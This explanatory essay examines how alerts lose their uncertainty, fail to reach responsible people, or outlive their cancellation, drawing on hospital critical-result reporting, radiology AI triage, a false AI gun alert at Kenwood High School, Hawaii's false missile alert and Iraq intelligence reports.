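One way to avoid many of these losses is to let a language model write the explanation but not the score, the source or the verdict. Ordinary software can copy those into every version of the alert. At the station, the supervisor's screen might show this:

| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.71 | Copied from the detector |
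| Record of similar alerts | 2 of 902 were real | Calculated from past alerts |
| Source | Camera 14, 17:42 | Copied from the detector |
| Verdict | Undecided: "could be a tripod" | Copied from the reviewer |
| Explanation | "A man on platform 2 is holding a long, dark object" | Written by a language model |

The experiments with chains support this design indirectly, because models distorted texts less when they had less freedom to reword them, and copying leaves none. But those experiments measured changes to whole texts, so they don't show how much better people would understand an alert with fixed fields.

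Copying preserves mistakes as well as uncertainty. If the first field contained a language model's uncalibrated "90%", every later reader would see the same misleading number. The record of similar alerts avoids this because it comes from counting past outcomes.

The explanation can also contradict the fields beside it. A busy supervisor may read "armed man on platform 2" and miss the word "undecided" in the row above. The software could put the verdict first and withhold any explanation that calls the man armed while the reviewer is undecided. It should also copy the reviewer's own words, because a supervisor who sees only "undecided" won't know to look for a tripod.

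## Critical test results: getting an urgent finding to someone who acts

An alert can keep its score, source and verdict and still do no good because nobody acts on it. This problem is familiar in hospitals, where the people who find a dangerous result in a blood test or scan are seldom the ones treating the patient. They have to find the right doctor or nurse, often at night, and make sure the message gets through.

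Laboratories call a result critical when it suggests the patient may be in immediate danger. In a College of American Pathologists study of 121 institutions, about 2 percent of results at the typical laboratory met that standard, according to CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008).

### From the laboratory to the bedside

In an invented case, a laboratory machine measures a potassium level of 7.1 in a ward patient's blood at 2:10 a.m. The normal range ends at about 5, and a level of 7.1 can stop the heart. The technologist finds potassium on the laboratory's list of critical values, then looks at the sample. It is slightly pink, a sign that some red blood cells may have burst during the blood draw. Burst cells release potassium, which can make a healthy patient's level look dangerous, so this patient's true level may be lower.

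The technologist looks up who is responsible for the patient and phones the ward within the hospital's time limit. The nurse who answers writes down the patient's name, the result and the warning about the sample, then reads them back. The technologist corrects any mistake and records who took the call and when. The nurse calls the doctor, who orders a heart tracing and a second blood sample and will start treatment at once if the tracing looks abnormal.

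The warning about the pink sample conveys this alert's uncertainty, and it is the easiest part to leave out because the laboratory's list of critical values contains only numbers.

### What American hospitals must do

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lets them decide most of the details of how they report critical results. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require each hospital to have written procedures that define critical results, specify who reports them to whom, and set an acceptable time for reporting a result once it is available. Hospitals must also evaluate how promptly their staff report these results. The standard is now numbered NPG.01.02.01, but the *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) still use its old number, NPSG.02.03.01.

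The hospital standard doesn't mention read-back. A separate rule used to require staff to write down a critical result they received by word of mouth and read it back before acting on it. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) list that rule as deleted, in a category for rules the commission has either replaced with more direct ones or moved to its guidance. Inspectors may therefore still expect read-back.

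The time limit covers only the reporting. A hospital could meet its target every night even if its doctors ignored half the calls.

### What read-back catches

*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of read-back at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff asked the people they phoned to repeat the message. The repetitions exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5 percent), which the callers corrected. Calls to doctors had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls. Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of staff time for each error corrected.

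That is very little effort, even if most of the errors would have done no harm. The researchers did not measure how many would have. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) also found a benefit in simulated emergencies.

But read-back can't restore a warning that the caller left out, such as the one about the pink sample. A receiver can also repeat a word without knowing what it implies. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy told the nurses that it was a penicillin derivative. The patient came to no harm, but reading back the drug's name would not have revealed the problem.

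A summary in the receiver's own words, as in I-PASS, tests understanding better than a read-back does, but it is a worse way to check a number. An urgent call about an AI alert may need both. At the railway station, the supervisor could have asked the police dispatcher to repeat the platform number and then to say how sure anyone was about the gun. The caller also has to notice when the receiver leaves out the uncertainty. "Gunman, platform 2" sounds like a correct read-back of "possible gunman, platform 2", and a caller in a hurry may well accept it.

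### When the laboratory can't find the right person

Read-back can't help if nobody answers the phone. The College of American Pathologists study *Notification of critical results* (2008) examined 3,545 reports of critical results for inpatients and emergency patients, and found a median time of 56 minutes from taking the sample to notifying someone. CAP Today's *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit* reports that laboratories gave up on a small percentage of calls. Even 1 percent of the 3,545 would be about 35 undelivered critical results.

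Smaller and more rural hospitals tended to be faster. Valenstein, who worked on the study, suggested that this was because they have fewer people to call and their laboratory staff know better how to reach them.

In late 2015, a survey of 69 Nigerian laboratories, *Critical values notification*, found that 51 had no procedure for when they couldn't reach the person caring for the patient, and 40 had no time limit for reporting. Of the 38 that reported by telephone, only 9 used read-back.

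*National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* lists the reasons Chinese laboratories gave for not reporting some critical results. For outpatients, the most common reason was that the test request form had no contact details for the clinician. For inpatients, laboratory staff most often forgot to report the result or couldn't get through because of faulty equipment.

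A critical result can reach the ward without reaching anyone who can treat the patient. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* surveyed about 560 staff in Kuwait on who takes calls about critical results, allowing more than one answer. Sixty-four percent named the doctor who had ordered the test and 61 percent named nurses, but 10 percent said that anyone working on the ward might take the call. When someone other than a doctor takes it, the laboratory can record a successful notification before any doctor knows about the result. A nurse can be a good first contact because they can gather other information about the patient before calling the doctor, but this adds another handoff.

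### Opened but not acted on

"We told them" can describe four different situations.

| What has happened | How the sender might know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The message is in the receiver's inbox | Nobody opens it |
| Acknowledgement | Someone has opened it or answered the call | They misunderstand it |
| Understanding | The receiver can explain the result and any doubt about it | They leave it to a colleague |
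| Action | Someone has ordered a test or started treatment | The action is wrong or too late |

Computers record the first two easily, so organisations are tempted to treat them as evidence of the others. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) measured how misleading that can be at a veterans' medical centre in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Over eight months, radiologists there sent electronic alerts about 1,196 of 123,638 scans and X-rays. Software recorded whether any recipient opened each alert within two weeks. The researchers then searched the patients' records for a response within four weeks, such as a further test, and phoned the clinicians if they found none.

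| Alert | Number | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 | 7.3% |
| Not opened | 217 | 9.7% |
| All | 1,196 | 7.7% |

The difference in timely follow-up between opened and unopened alerts was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 92 alerts without timely follow-up, about 71 had been opened. If the hospital had chased only unopened alerts, it would have missed more than three-quarters of those 92. It would also have chased nearly 200 alerts that didn't need it, often because a clinician had seen the report in the patient's record without opening the alert.

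Sixty-two of the 92 neglected results raised some suspicion of a new cancer, and 11 had led to a cancer diagnosis within nine months. After the researchers phoned, clinicians took the right action within a week in half of the 92 cases.

When a chest image showed only a "non-specific density", a patch that could be many things, the finding was more likely than others to go without follow-up. This fits the idea that people put off uncertain findings, but the evidence for the difference was weak, and it was one of several comparisons. The odds of missed follow-up were 88 percent lower when radiologists also phoned about an electronic alert. But as Singh and colleagues point out, radiologists probably phoned only about emergencies, which clinicians would have treated quickly anyway.

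### Two recipients, and nobody responsible

The Houston system usually alerted the clinician who had ordered the test. If that was a trainee, a specialist or someone standing in for a colleague, it also alerted the patient's regular doctor. A second alert looks like a sensible precaution, because if two people each overlooked 7 percent of alerts independently, both would overlook the same one only about 0.5 percent of the time.

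The odds of missed follow-up were about twice as high when the system alerted two people, even though Singh and colleagues counted an alert as followed up if either of them acted. The odds that nobody opened the alert were also about twice as high. Each recipient may have assumed that the other would deal with it. When the researchers phoned, seven clinicians volunteered that someone else was responsible.

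The second recipient may not fully explain the result. The system sent two alerts only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the test, and that person may know the patient less well or be about to move to another department. The plausible effects also ranged widely, from almost no difference to more than three times the odds. Still, the result is a strong reason not to count on extra recipients as a safeguard.

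It is better to make one named person responsible and send everyone else a copy marked "for information". If the responsible person doesn't accept the alert within a set time, the software can pass responsibility to the next person and tell both. With the cancelled school alerts, extra recipients caused the opposite problem, because one group acted after another had stood down.

### When the first result was wrong

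Suppose the laboratory discovers that it mixed up two samples, and the potassium of 7.1 belongs to a patient on another ward. It now has to make two urgent calls, because the first patient may be getting drugs to lower a potassium level that was normal all along, and nobody is treating the second. Correcting the first report on a screen would help neither patient unless someone happened to look.

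The federal regulation on laboratory reports, 42 CFR 493.1291, requires American laboratories to issue a corrected report promptly and keep the original. The original explains why the doctor gave drugs that the corrected result doesn't justify. If the laboratory overwrote a wrong potassium result, for example, the record would show a doctor treating a normal level for no reason. Croatian national guidance, *Post-analytical laboratory work*, also tells laboratories to document every correction and preserve evidence of the initial result, and recommends that they monitor the reasons for corrections.

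In radiology, the first reading of a scan may be preliminary. At night, a trainee may read a head scan so that emergency doctors can decide what to do, and a senior radiologist issues the final report in the morning. If the trainee saw nothing wrong but the senior radiologist finds a small bleed, the patient may already be at home and the emergency doctor asleep. That doctor may have written "CT normal" in the notes without saying that the reading was preliminary. Whoever amends the report therefore needs to contact someone who can call the patient back, and to say what has changed, because a doctor who has already seen one report may only glance at the next.

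Hospitals can't assume that anyone will look at a report after the patient leaves. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined 1,654 radiology reports for patients sent home from an Australian emergency department that had not yet introduced an electronic system for acknowledging results. For 29 percent of the reports, there was no record that anyone had acknowledged them. Doctors may have read some of these without recording it, but the hospital couldn't tell which.

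### AI triage and the radiologist's verdict

Radiology departments now use AI to find urgent scans before a radiologist reads them. The software looks for signs such as bleeding in the brain, moves suspicious scans up the queue, and may also alert the treating team. The radiologist still reads the scan, so the process includes an expert check.

The time AI triage saves varies widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, cites a hospital study in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. In another study of patients with blocked brain arteries, AI was associated with notifying the stroke team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure to reach the blockage 23 minutes sooner. But *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that Savage and colleagues found no significant improvement in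 reporting times across 9,954 head scans. The average times with and without AI were less than three minutes apart. AI triage probably helps most where urgent scans would otherwise wait for hours, and much less where radiologists already read them quickly.

These alerts are far more reliable than the gun alerts in Baltimore County. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) followed three AI tools that detect brain bleeds over more than 15 months of routine use.

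| Tool | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Bleeds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 565 | 153 | 79% | 15 of 580 |
| Second | 227 | 80 | 74% | 11 of 238 |
| Third | 264 | 60 | 81% | 19 of 283 |

Bleeds were common in these scans, which raises the share of true alerts. Of the scans the third tool examined, 26 percent showed a bleed. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), a study of 682 trauma cases, found bleeds in only 9.6 percent of patients with minor injuries. If the third tool kept the same error rates on those patients, only about 57 percent of its alerts would be true. A hospital that buys such a tool for a different group of patients therefore needs to count its own false alerts.

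Radiologists will often have to overrule the software, and sometimes they will be wrong. The multicentre study shows two bleeds that the software detected but radiologists left out of their reports. In one case, the software found only part of the bleed and got the type of bleed wrong. A radiologist who could only accept or reject that alert might reasonably have rejected it, and the hospital would then have lost a correct warning that there was a bleed.

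The trauma study found that junior radiologists and AI together did better than either alone. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* also concludes that AI should support radiologists rather than replace them. But a doctor can't tell from better average performance whether to believe the radiologist or the AI when they disagree about a particular patient.

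Savage and colleagues had one of six experienced neuroradiologists independently review each of the 447 scans, out of 9,954, on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, to find out which was right. These reviews were part of the research, not the patients' routine care, and there is little evidence on what hospitals normally do about such conflicts. If the software has alerted only the radiologist, the radiologist's report can settle the matter. But if it has also alerted the stroke team, a report of "no bleed" may be in the patient's record while the team still has the alert on their phones.

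A hospital could copy the researchers and send every disagreement between the software and the radiologist to a second radiologist. At the rate in the Savage study, that would mean rereading about one scan in 22. The second radiologist would catch some mistakes by the software and some by the first radiologist, but not bleeds that both had missed, because those scans would not be sent for rereading. The researchers would have missed those bleeds too, since they accepted any agreement between the software and the radiologist as correct.

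## Cancelled alerts and withdrawn reports that people still act on

A radiologist's verdict that there is no bleed is no use to a stroke team that never receives it.

A cancellation can fail in four ways. Nobody may send it, or it may go to the wrong people. It may not link to the original, so anyone who finds the original later sees no sign that it was cancelled. Or the right person may receive it but not read it. Even people who do read a correction often keep using some of the information it corrected.

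### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a bag of crisps while he and three other teenagers waited outside Kenwood High School for a lift home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
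| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in about two minutes, which left 11 minutes to stop the principal's report and 17 to stop the police. One of the three reviewers was the police department's own schools facilitator, and ten of the fifteen people who received the alert worked for the department. But the precinct got its information from the school resource officer, who got it from the principal.

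"Suspicious person with a weapon" is also very different from the alert the software sent. It leaves out that software had picked out an object, that people had checked the picture, and that they had found no gun. An officer driving to that call would reasonably assume that somebody had seen an armed person.

Allen told WMAR-2 News, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that about eight police cars arrived and that officers got out with their guns pointed at him. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, then showed him the picture from the alert. In body camera footage described in WMAR-2 News's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several officers study the picture together and conclude that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. Having already found a bag made it easier for them to see one in the picture, but the three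 reviewers had also seen no gun, without knowing about the bag.

### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

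So the principal received the cancellation but did not read it. The alert's design made this more likely because the picture and the verdict arrived separately on the same small screen. Examining the picture closely made the principal less likely to notice that someone else had already reviewed it.

The principal's call created a second problem because Omnilert could send a cancellation to everyone on its list but could not identify the people they had telephoned. Nobody sent the cancellation to the officers on their way to the school. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general similarly warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

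Under the district's rules, a principal with a concern should have contacted the central safety office, not the police. Officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live but produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. The investigation found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. A principal who had never practised with a cancelled alert might not have known that such a message existed or where to find it.

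The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and police that November.

Sending alerts to fewer people would probably help most, because it leaves fewer ways for an alert to bypass its reviewers. But a principal may know that the drama club is rehearsing with a replica rifle, or may be close enough to warn pupils if the gun is real. The district could still use what principals know if it sent them the alert only after the reviewers had decided, but in a real shooting the principals would lose a minute or two.

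### The defence, and what the lawsuit alleges

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting people who then checked whether the threat was real. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

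Each of these statements is defensible on its own. The software is meant to flag doubtful objects for human review, the reviewers rejected this one, and the officers had a report of an armed person. But nobody was responsible for the steps in between. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that very bad outcomes usually have several points of failure.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how bad the original mistake was. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image but declined to release it, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who had seen the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag, and found no evidence of racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and has asked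 whether the principal would have reported white students.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their claims. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee, gives the complaint's account of the missing 11 minutes. The students allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before the district saw it. The students also allege that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the police.

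If that is right, everyone who received the screenshot would have seen an active gun alert at 7:17, even though the reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. An app can change an alert's label to "cancelled", but that doesn't change a screenshot someone has already taken.

According to the complaint, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. After they found nothing, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," so at least one of them seems to have known by then that software had raised the alarm. None of the responding officers had seen the cancellation.

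Another allegation, from a Lawyers' Committee press release (2026), is that the system reported a 90 percent probability of a gun on campus to the school. Fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts required a call to the police, so if Omnilert routinely attached figures like that, a principal would have been wrong to read them as the chance that there was a gun. A principal who saw "90%" would also have had some reason to doubt a cancellation notice with no explanation.

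The complaint says officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*. This goes further than the inspector general's findings, since the district had a procedure for reviewing and cancelling alerts, and it worked. The district seems to have lacked a way to make the result binding on everyone else.

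Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued. It also said that the safety staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that "everyone who received it was notified", according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). This is compatible with the principal's account, because a company can notify someone who never reads the notice, just as a doctor can open an alert and do nothing about it.

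The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers propose that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either measure could have stopped the police response. The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when a principal has only the picture the reviewers have already rejected, but the rule would need an exception for new evidence, because waiting for agreement would be dangerous if the principal could see a gun.

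### The fabricator notice that left the report in place

American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake in 2002, though they had far more time to correct it. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into why the agencies were so wrong about Iraq's weapons, describes the mistake in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

In February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency debriefed an Iraqi referred by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons so that inspectors wouldn't find them. The CIA's clandestine service and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a fabricator notice, the formal warning that a source has invented information.

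In July, analysts began using his report again. It contributed to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and to Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations, which made the case for war. According to the commission, this happened because the agency had issued the notice but had never recalled the report.

In this case a cancellation notice existed, but nobody had linked it to the original report. An analyst who searched for "mobile laboratories" that summer would find the report unchanged since March, and would learn that its source was a fabricator only by also finding or remembering the notice.

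The case for the mobile laboratories rested chiefly on a different source, codenamed Curveball. The report's main effect was to make his account look better supported, because the fabricator seemed to confirm it. If the report had been withdrawn, the estimate would still have included the claim, but with less apparent corroboration. Withdrawn reports commonly do harm in this way, and the harm is hard to notice because readers remember the conclusion but not the sources that supported it.

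Scientists have the same difficulty with retracted papers. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) studied citations of a trial report that a journal had retracted for falsified data. Of the 112 post-retraction citations whose context they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Some of the citing scientists may have used copies they had saved years earlier, which, like the screenshot at Kenwood, a later notice couldn't change.

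### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The false missile alert in Hawaii is a clear case of a correction that took too long to send, although it involved no AI. On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill. The recorded message said "exercise" several times but also included the words "this is not a drill". An officer, who later said they had believed the attack was real, sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and people should take shelter.

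*Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*, the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report, reconstructs what followed.

| Time | What the agency or governor did | Who learned that the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The agency sends the alert | Nobody |
| 8:09 a.m. | The agency tells the governor | The governor |
| 8:10 a.m. | The agency tells the military and the Honolulu police | Officials |
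| 8:12 a.m. | The agency cancels the alert in the warning system | Nobody new |
| 8:20 a.m. | The agency posts on social media | People who happened to look |
| 8:24 a.m. | The governor posts on Twitter | People who happened to look |
| 8:45 a.m. | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters | Nearly everyone who had received the alert |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the warning system from sending the alert to any more phones, but it did nothing on phones that had already received it. "Cancel" looked like the right button to an operator, but it didn't correct anyone who already believed the alert.

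For most people, the failure was that nobody sent them a correction until 8:45. Before that, the news that the alarm was false reached too few of the people who needed it. The agency had a missile warning ready to send but no prepared message for a false alarm, so staff had to write one and work out how they were allowed to send it. The governor later admitted he didn't know the login for the Twitter account, which probably added to the delay.

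Preparing a correction in advance would have taken almost no effort. Staff at the station with the gun detector could write theirs with blanks for the platform and the time, then send it by every route the alert had taken. Alerts passed on by telephone are harder to correct, because callers have to remember whom they rang.

A slow correction can also damage trust in the next warning. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat*, compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after. Mistrust of the authorities was a theme only in the later group, which is understandable because people had just spent half an hour expecting to die. Tweets are, however, a poor sample of public opinion.

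### When people read the correction and still use the original

Better delivery of the corrections would probably have prevented most of the harm in these cases. But it isn't always enough, because people can read, believe and remember a correction and still reason as if the original were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In an experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many people still blamed the paint or the gas. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues reviewed such experiments in *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012) and concluded that a retraction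 at best halves the number of times people refer to the false claim.

Two reviews that pooled many experiments disagree about how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. Both compare people who read a false claim and its correction with people who never saw the claim. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a large difference, while *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found a very small one. The last column of the table converts their results into the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the claim and its correction leans further towards the claim than a randomly chosen person who never saw it. If corrections worked perfectly, that chance would be 50 percent.

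| Review | Participants | Remaining effect, in standard deviations | Chance of leaning further towards the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 6,878 | 0.75 to 1.06 | 70 to 77% |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | 6,527 | About 0.1 | 53% |

The reviews drew on different sets of experiments, and neither figure transfers directly to a control room, because most participants in this kind of research read about invented events and had no decision to make. Chan and colleagues also found that corrections had a large effect, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. Sending a correction is clearly worthwhile, even if the more pessimistic estimate of the original claim's remaining influence is right.

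Some of the remaining belief may be reasonable. In *The Rational Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen argue that someone who doubts the source of a correction should keep some belief in the original claim. Similarly, a reviewer's dismissal of an alert makes a weapon much less likely but doesn't rule one out, and an officer who knows the reviewer is careless should give the dismissal less weight. It is still a mistake to treat the alert as though nobody had checked it.

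Another explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, readers no longer know what exploded, and people seem to prefer an account with a false part to one with a missing part. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied on the paint and gas much less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. For an alert, this means that "it's a tripod" is a much stronger correction than "cancelled". The reviewer often knows what the object is and can say so in a few more words.

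Experiments suggest several other ways to make a correction work better:

- **Repeat the claim.** Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that retractions worked better when they restated the false claim. "The gun alert for platform 2 at 17:42 was wrong" should therefore do more than "alert cancelled", and a link to the original would help for the same reason.
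- **Send it early, from the same source.** Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim. They worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the claim several times.
- **Warn people about the effect.** In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang explained the effect to participants before they read the story. This reduced it, and adding an alternative explanation reduced it further, but some influence remained even then.

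Chan and colleagues found that false claims persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons to believe them. Someone who spends several minutes enlarging a picture to find the gun may be coming up with such reasons. If so, the principal at Kenwood might have hesitated to accept the cancellation even after reading it, though nothing in the inquiry shows this happened.

### When people remember the claim but forget why they doubted it

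A discredited message can become more persuasive over weeks. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on topics such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some students read that the author was a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read that the same article came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The table shows the net share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article's view.

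| When the researchers asked | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 23% | 7% |
| Four weeks later | 12% | 14% |

The trusted source had lost its advantage, and the distrusted one had become about twice as persuasive as before. This delayed increase is called the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason for doubt, or stop connecting it with the message, sooner than they forget the message.

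Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) reported a long series of experiments in which the effect appeared reliably only under certain conditions, including that people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a review of the accumulated evidence, also found a larger increase in persuasion when the doubt came afterwards, and when both the message and the doubt made a strong impression at first. A cancellation always comes after the alert, and an alert about a gun makes a strong impression.

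The sleeper effect is too slow to explain what happened at Kenwood, where only 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report. It could matter more for intelligence reports, such as the one analysts took up again two months after the fabricator notice, although the failure to withdraw that report is enough to explain its reuse. It could also affect the students. A teacher who heard about a gun alert in October might remember in March that there was something about that boy and a weapon, but forget that it was a bag of crisps.

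Reminding people of the source seems to undo the effect. Kelman and Hovland (1953), in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, found that the trusted source regained its advantage when they reminded participants three weeks later who had made the argument. A warning sent once in May works in July only if people remember it. If the warning is on the report itself, readers see it each time they open the report, even if they never saw the original notice.

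## Tracing an alert to its source and its earlier checks

A reader who finds a warning on a report at least knows which report to doubt, but the police dispatcher at the invented railway station couldn't tell from the calls that the supervisor and the station manager had both rung about the same footage. To judge how much to rely on the calls, the dispatcher needed answers to four questions.

| Question | True answer | What the dispatcher might assume |
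|---|---|---|
| What raised the alert? | Camera software | Someone saw a man with a gun |
| On what evidence? | A short, blurred clip | A clear view |
| Did a person look at that evidence? | Yes, and was unsure | Yes, and confirmed it |
| Are the two calls really one alert? | Yes | No, there are two witnesses |

Asking each caller "Did you see him yourself, and if not, who did?" would have settled much of this.

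### One alert counted twice

Suppose the odds of a gun were 1 to 100 before the first call, and the alert is ten times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't (a likelihood ratio of 10). The first call raises the odds to 10 to 100, a chance of about 9 percent. If the dispatcher treats the second call as independent, they multiply the odds by 10 again, and the chance rises to 50 percent. A third call would raise it to 91 percent, although the software raised only one alert and nobody has learned anything since.

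Dispatchers don't do this sum in their heads, but "we've had several calls about it" has much the same effect. The correct calculation is:

*combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first message × ratio for the second, given the first*

If the manager is only relaying the alert, the second ratio is 1, as it was for the ward doctor's copied diagnosis of gastritis.

Many pairs of messages are only partly independent. Suppose a second camera raises its own alert. Each camera alerts on 90 percent of guns and 9 percent of harmless objects, but an umbrella that sets off one will often set off the other. If the second camera alerts on 45 percent of the harmless objects that set off the first, and still on 90 percent of the guns, its alert has a ratio of only 2.

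| What the second message is | Combined ratio | Chance of a gun |
|---|---|---|
| The first alert, relayed by someone else | 10 | 9% |
| An alert from a similar camera | 20 | 17% |
| Independent evidence of equal strength | 100 | 50% |

Dismissing an independent report as a duplicate is also dangerous. If the second caller is a passenger who saw the man close up, a dispatcher who treats the call as a repeat discards the best evidence available. Messages with different origins can sound alike, so software that merges reports should compare their sources as well as their content.

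### Curveball, whom American analysts couldn't question

Curveball, the main source on Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he told them to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned it into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

The analysts who used the reports knew that they came from one man, so they didn't mistake the number of reports for the number of sources. But they couldn't find out how good his evidence was, because the Germans wouldn't let American officers interview him. The WMD Commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had thought its role was to pass the reports on, with no duty to check whether he was telling the truth. Analysts who received the reports later could easily assume that someone closer to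 him had checked.

In his speech to the United Nations, Colin Powell cited four sources for the laboratories, including Curveball and the fabricator. CIA officers first questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. The commission concluded that he had invented the story.

The Germans could have kept Curveball's name secret, as intelligence services have good reasons to do with their sources, while every report included a sentence such as "no American officer has interviewed this source, and nobody has verified his account".

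### How a child-safety report reaches the police

Reports of online child abuse pass through a similar chain on a far larger scale. American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of, although they don't have to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998.

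The platform supplies the file and whatever it knows about the user. NCMEC tries to work out where the user or the child is, then sends the report to the police. In the United States, it often goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which may investigate, pass it to a local force or close it. By the time a detective opens a report, software may have raised, sent and sorted it without anyone looking at the file.

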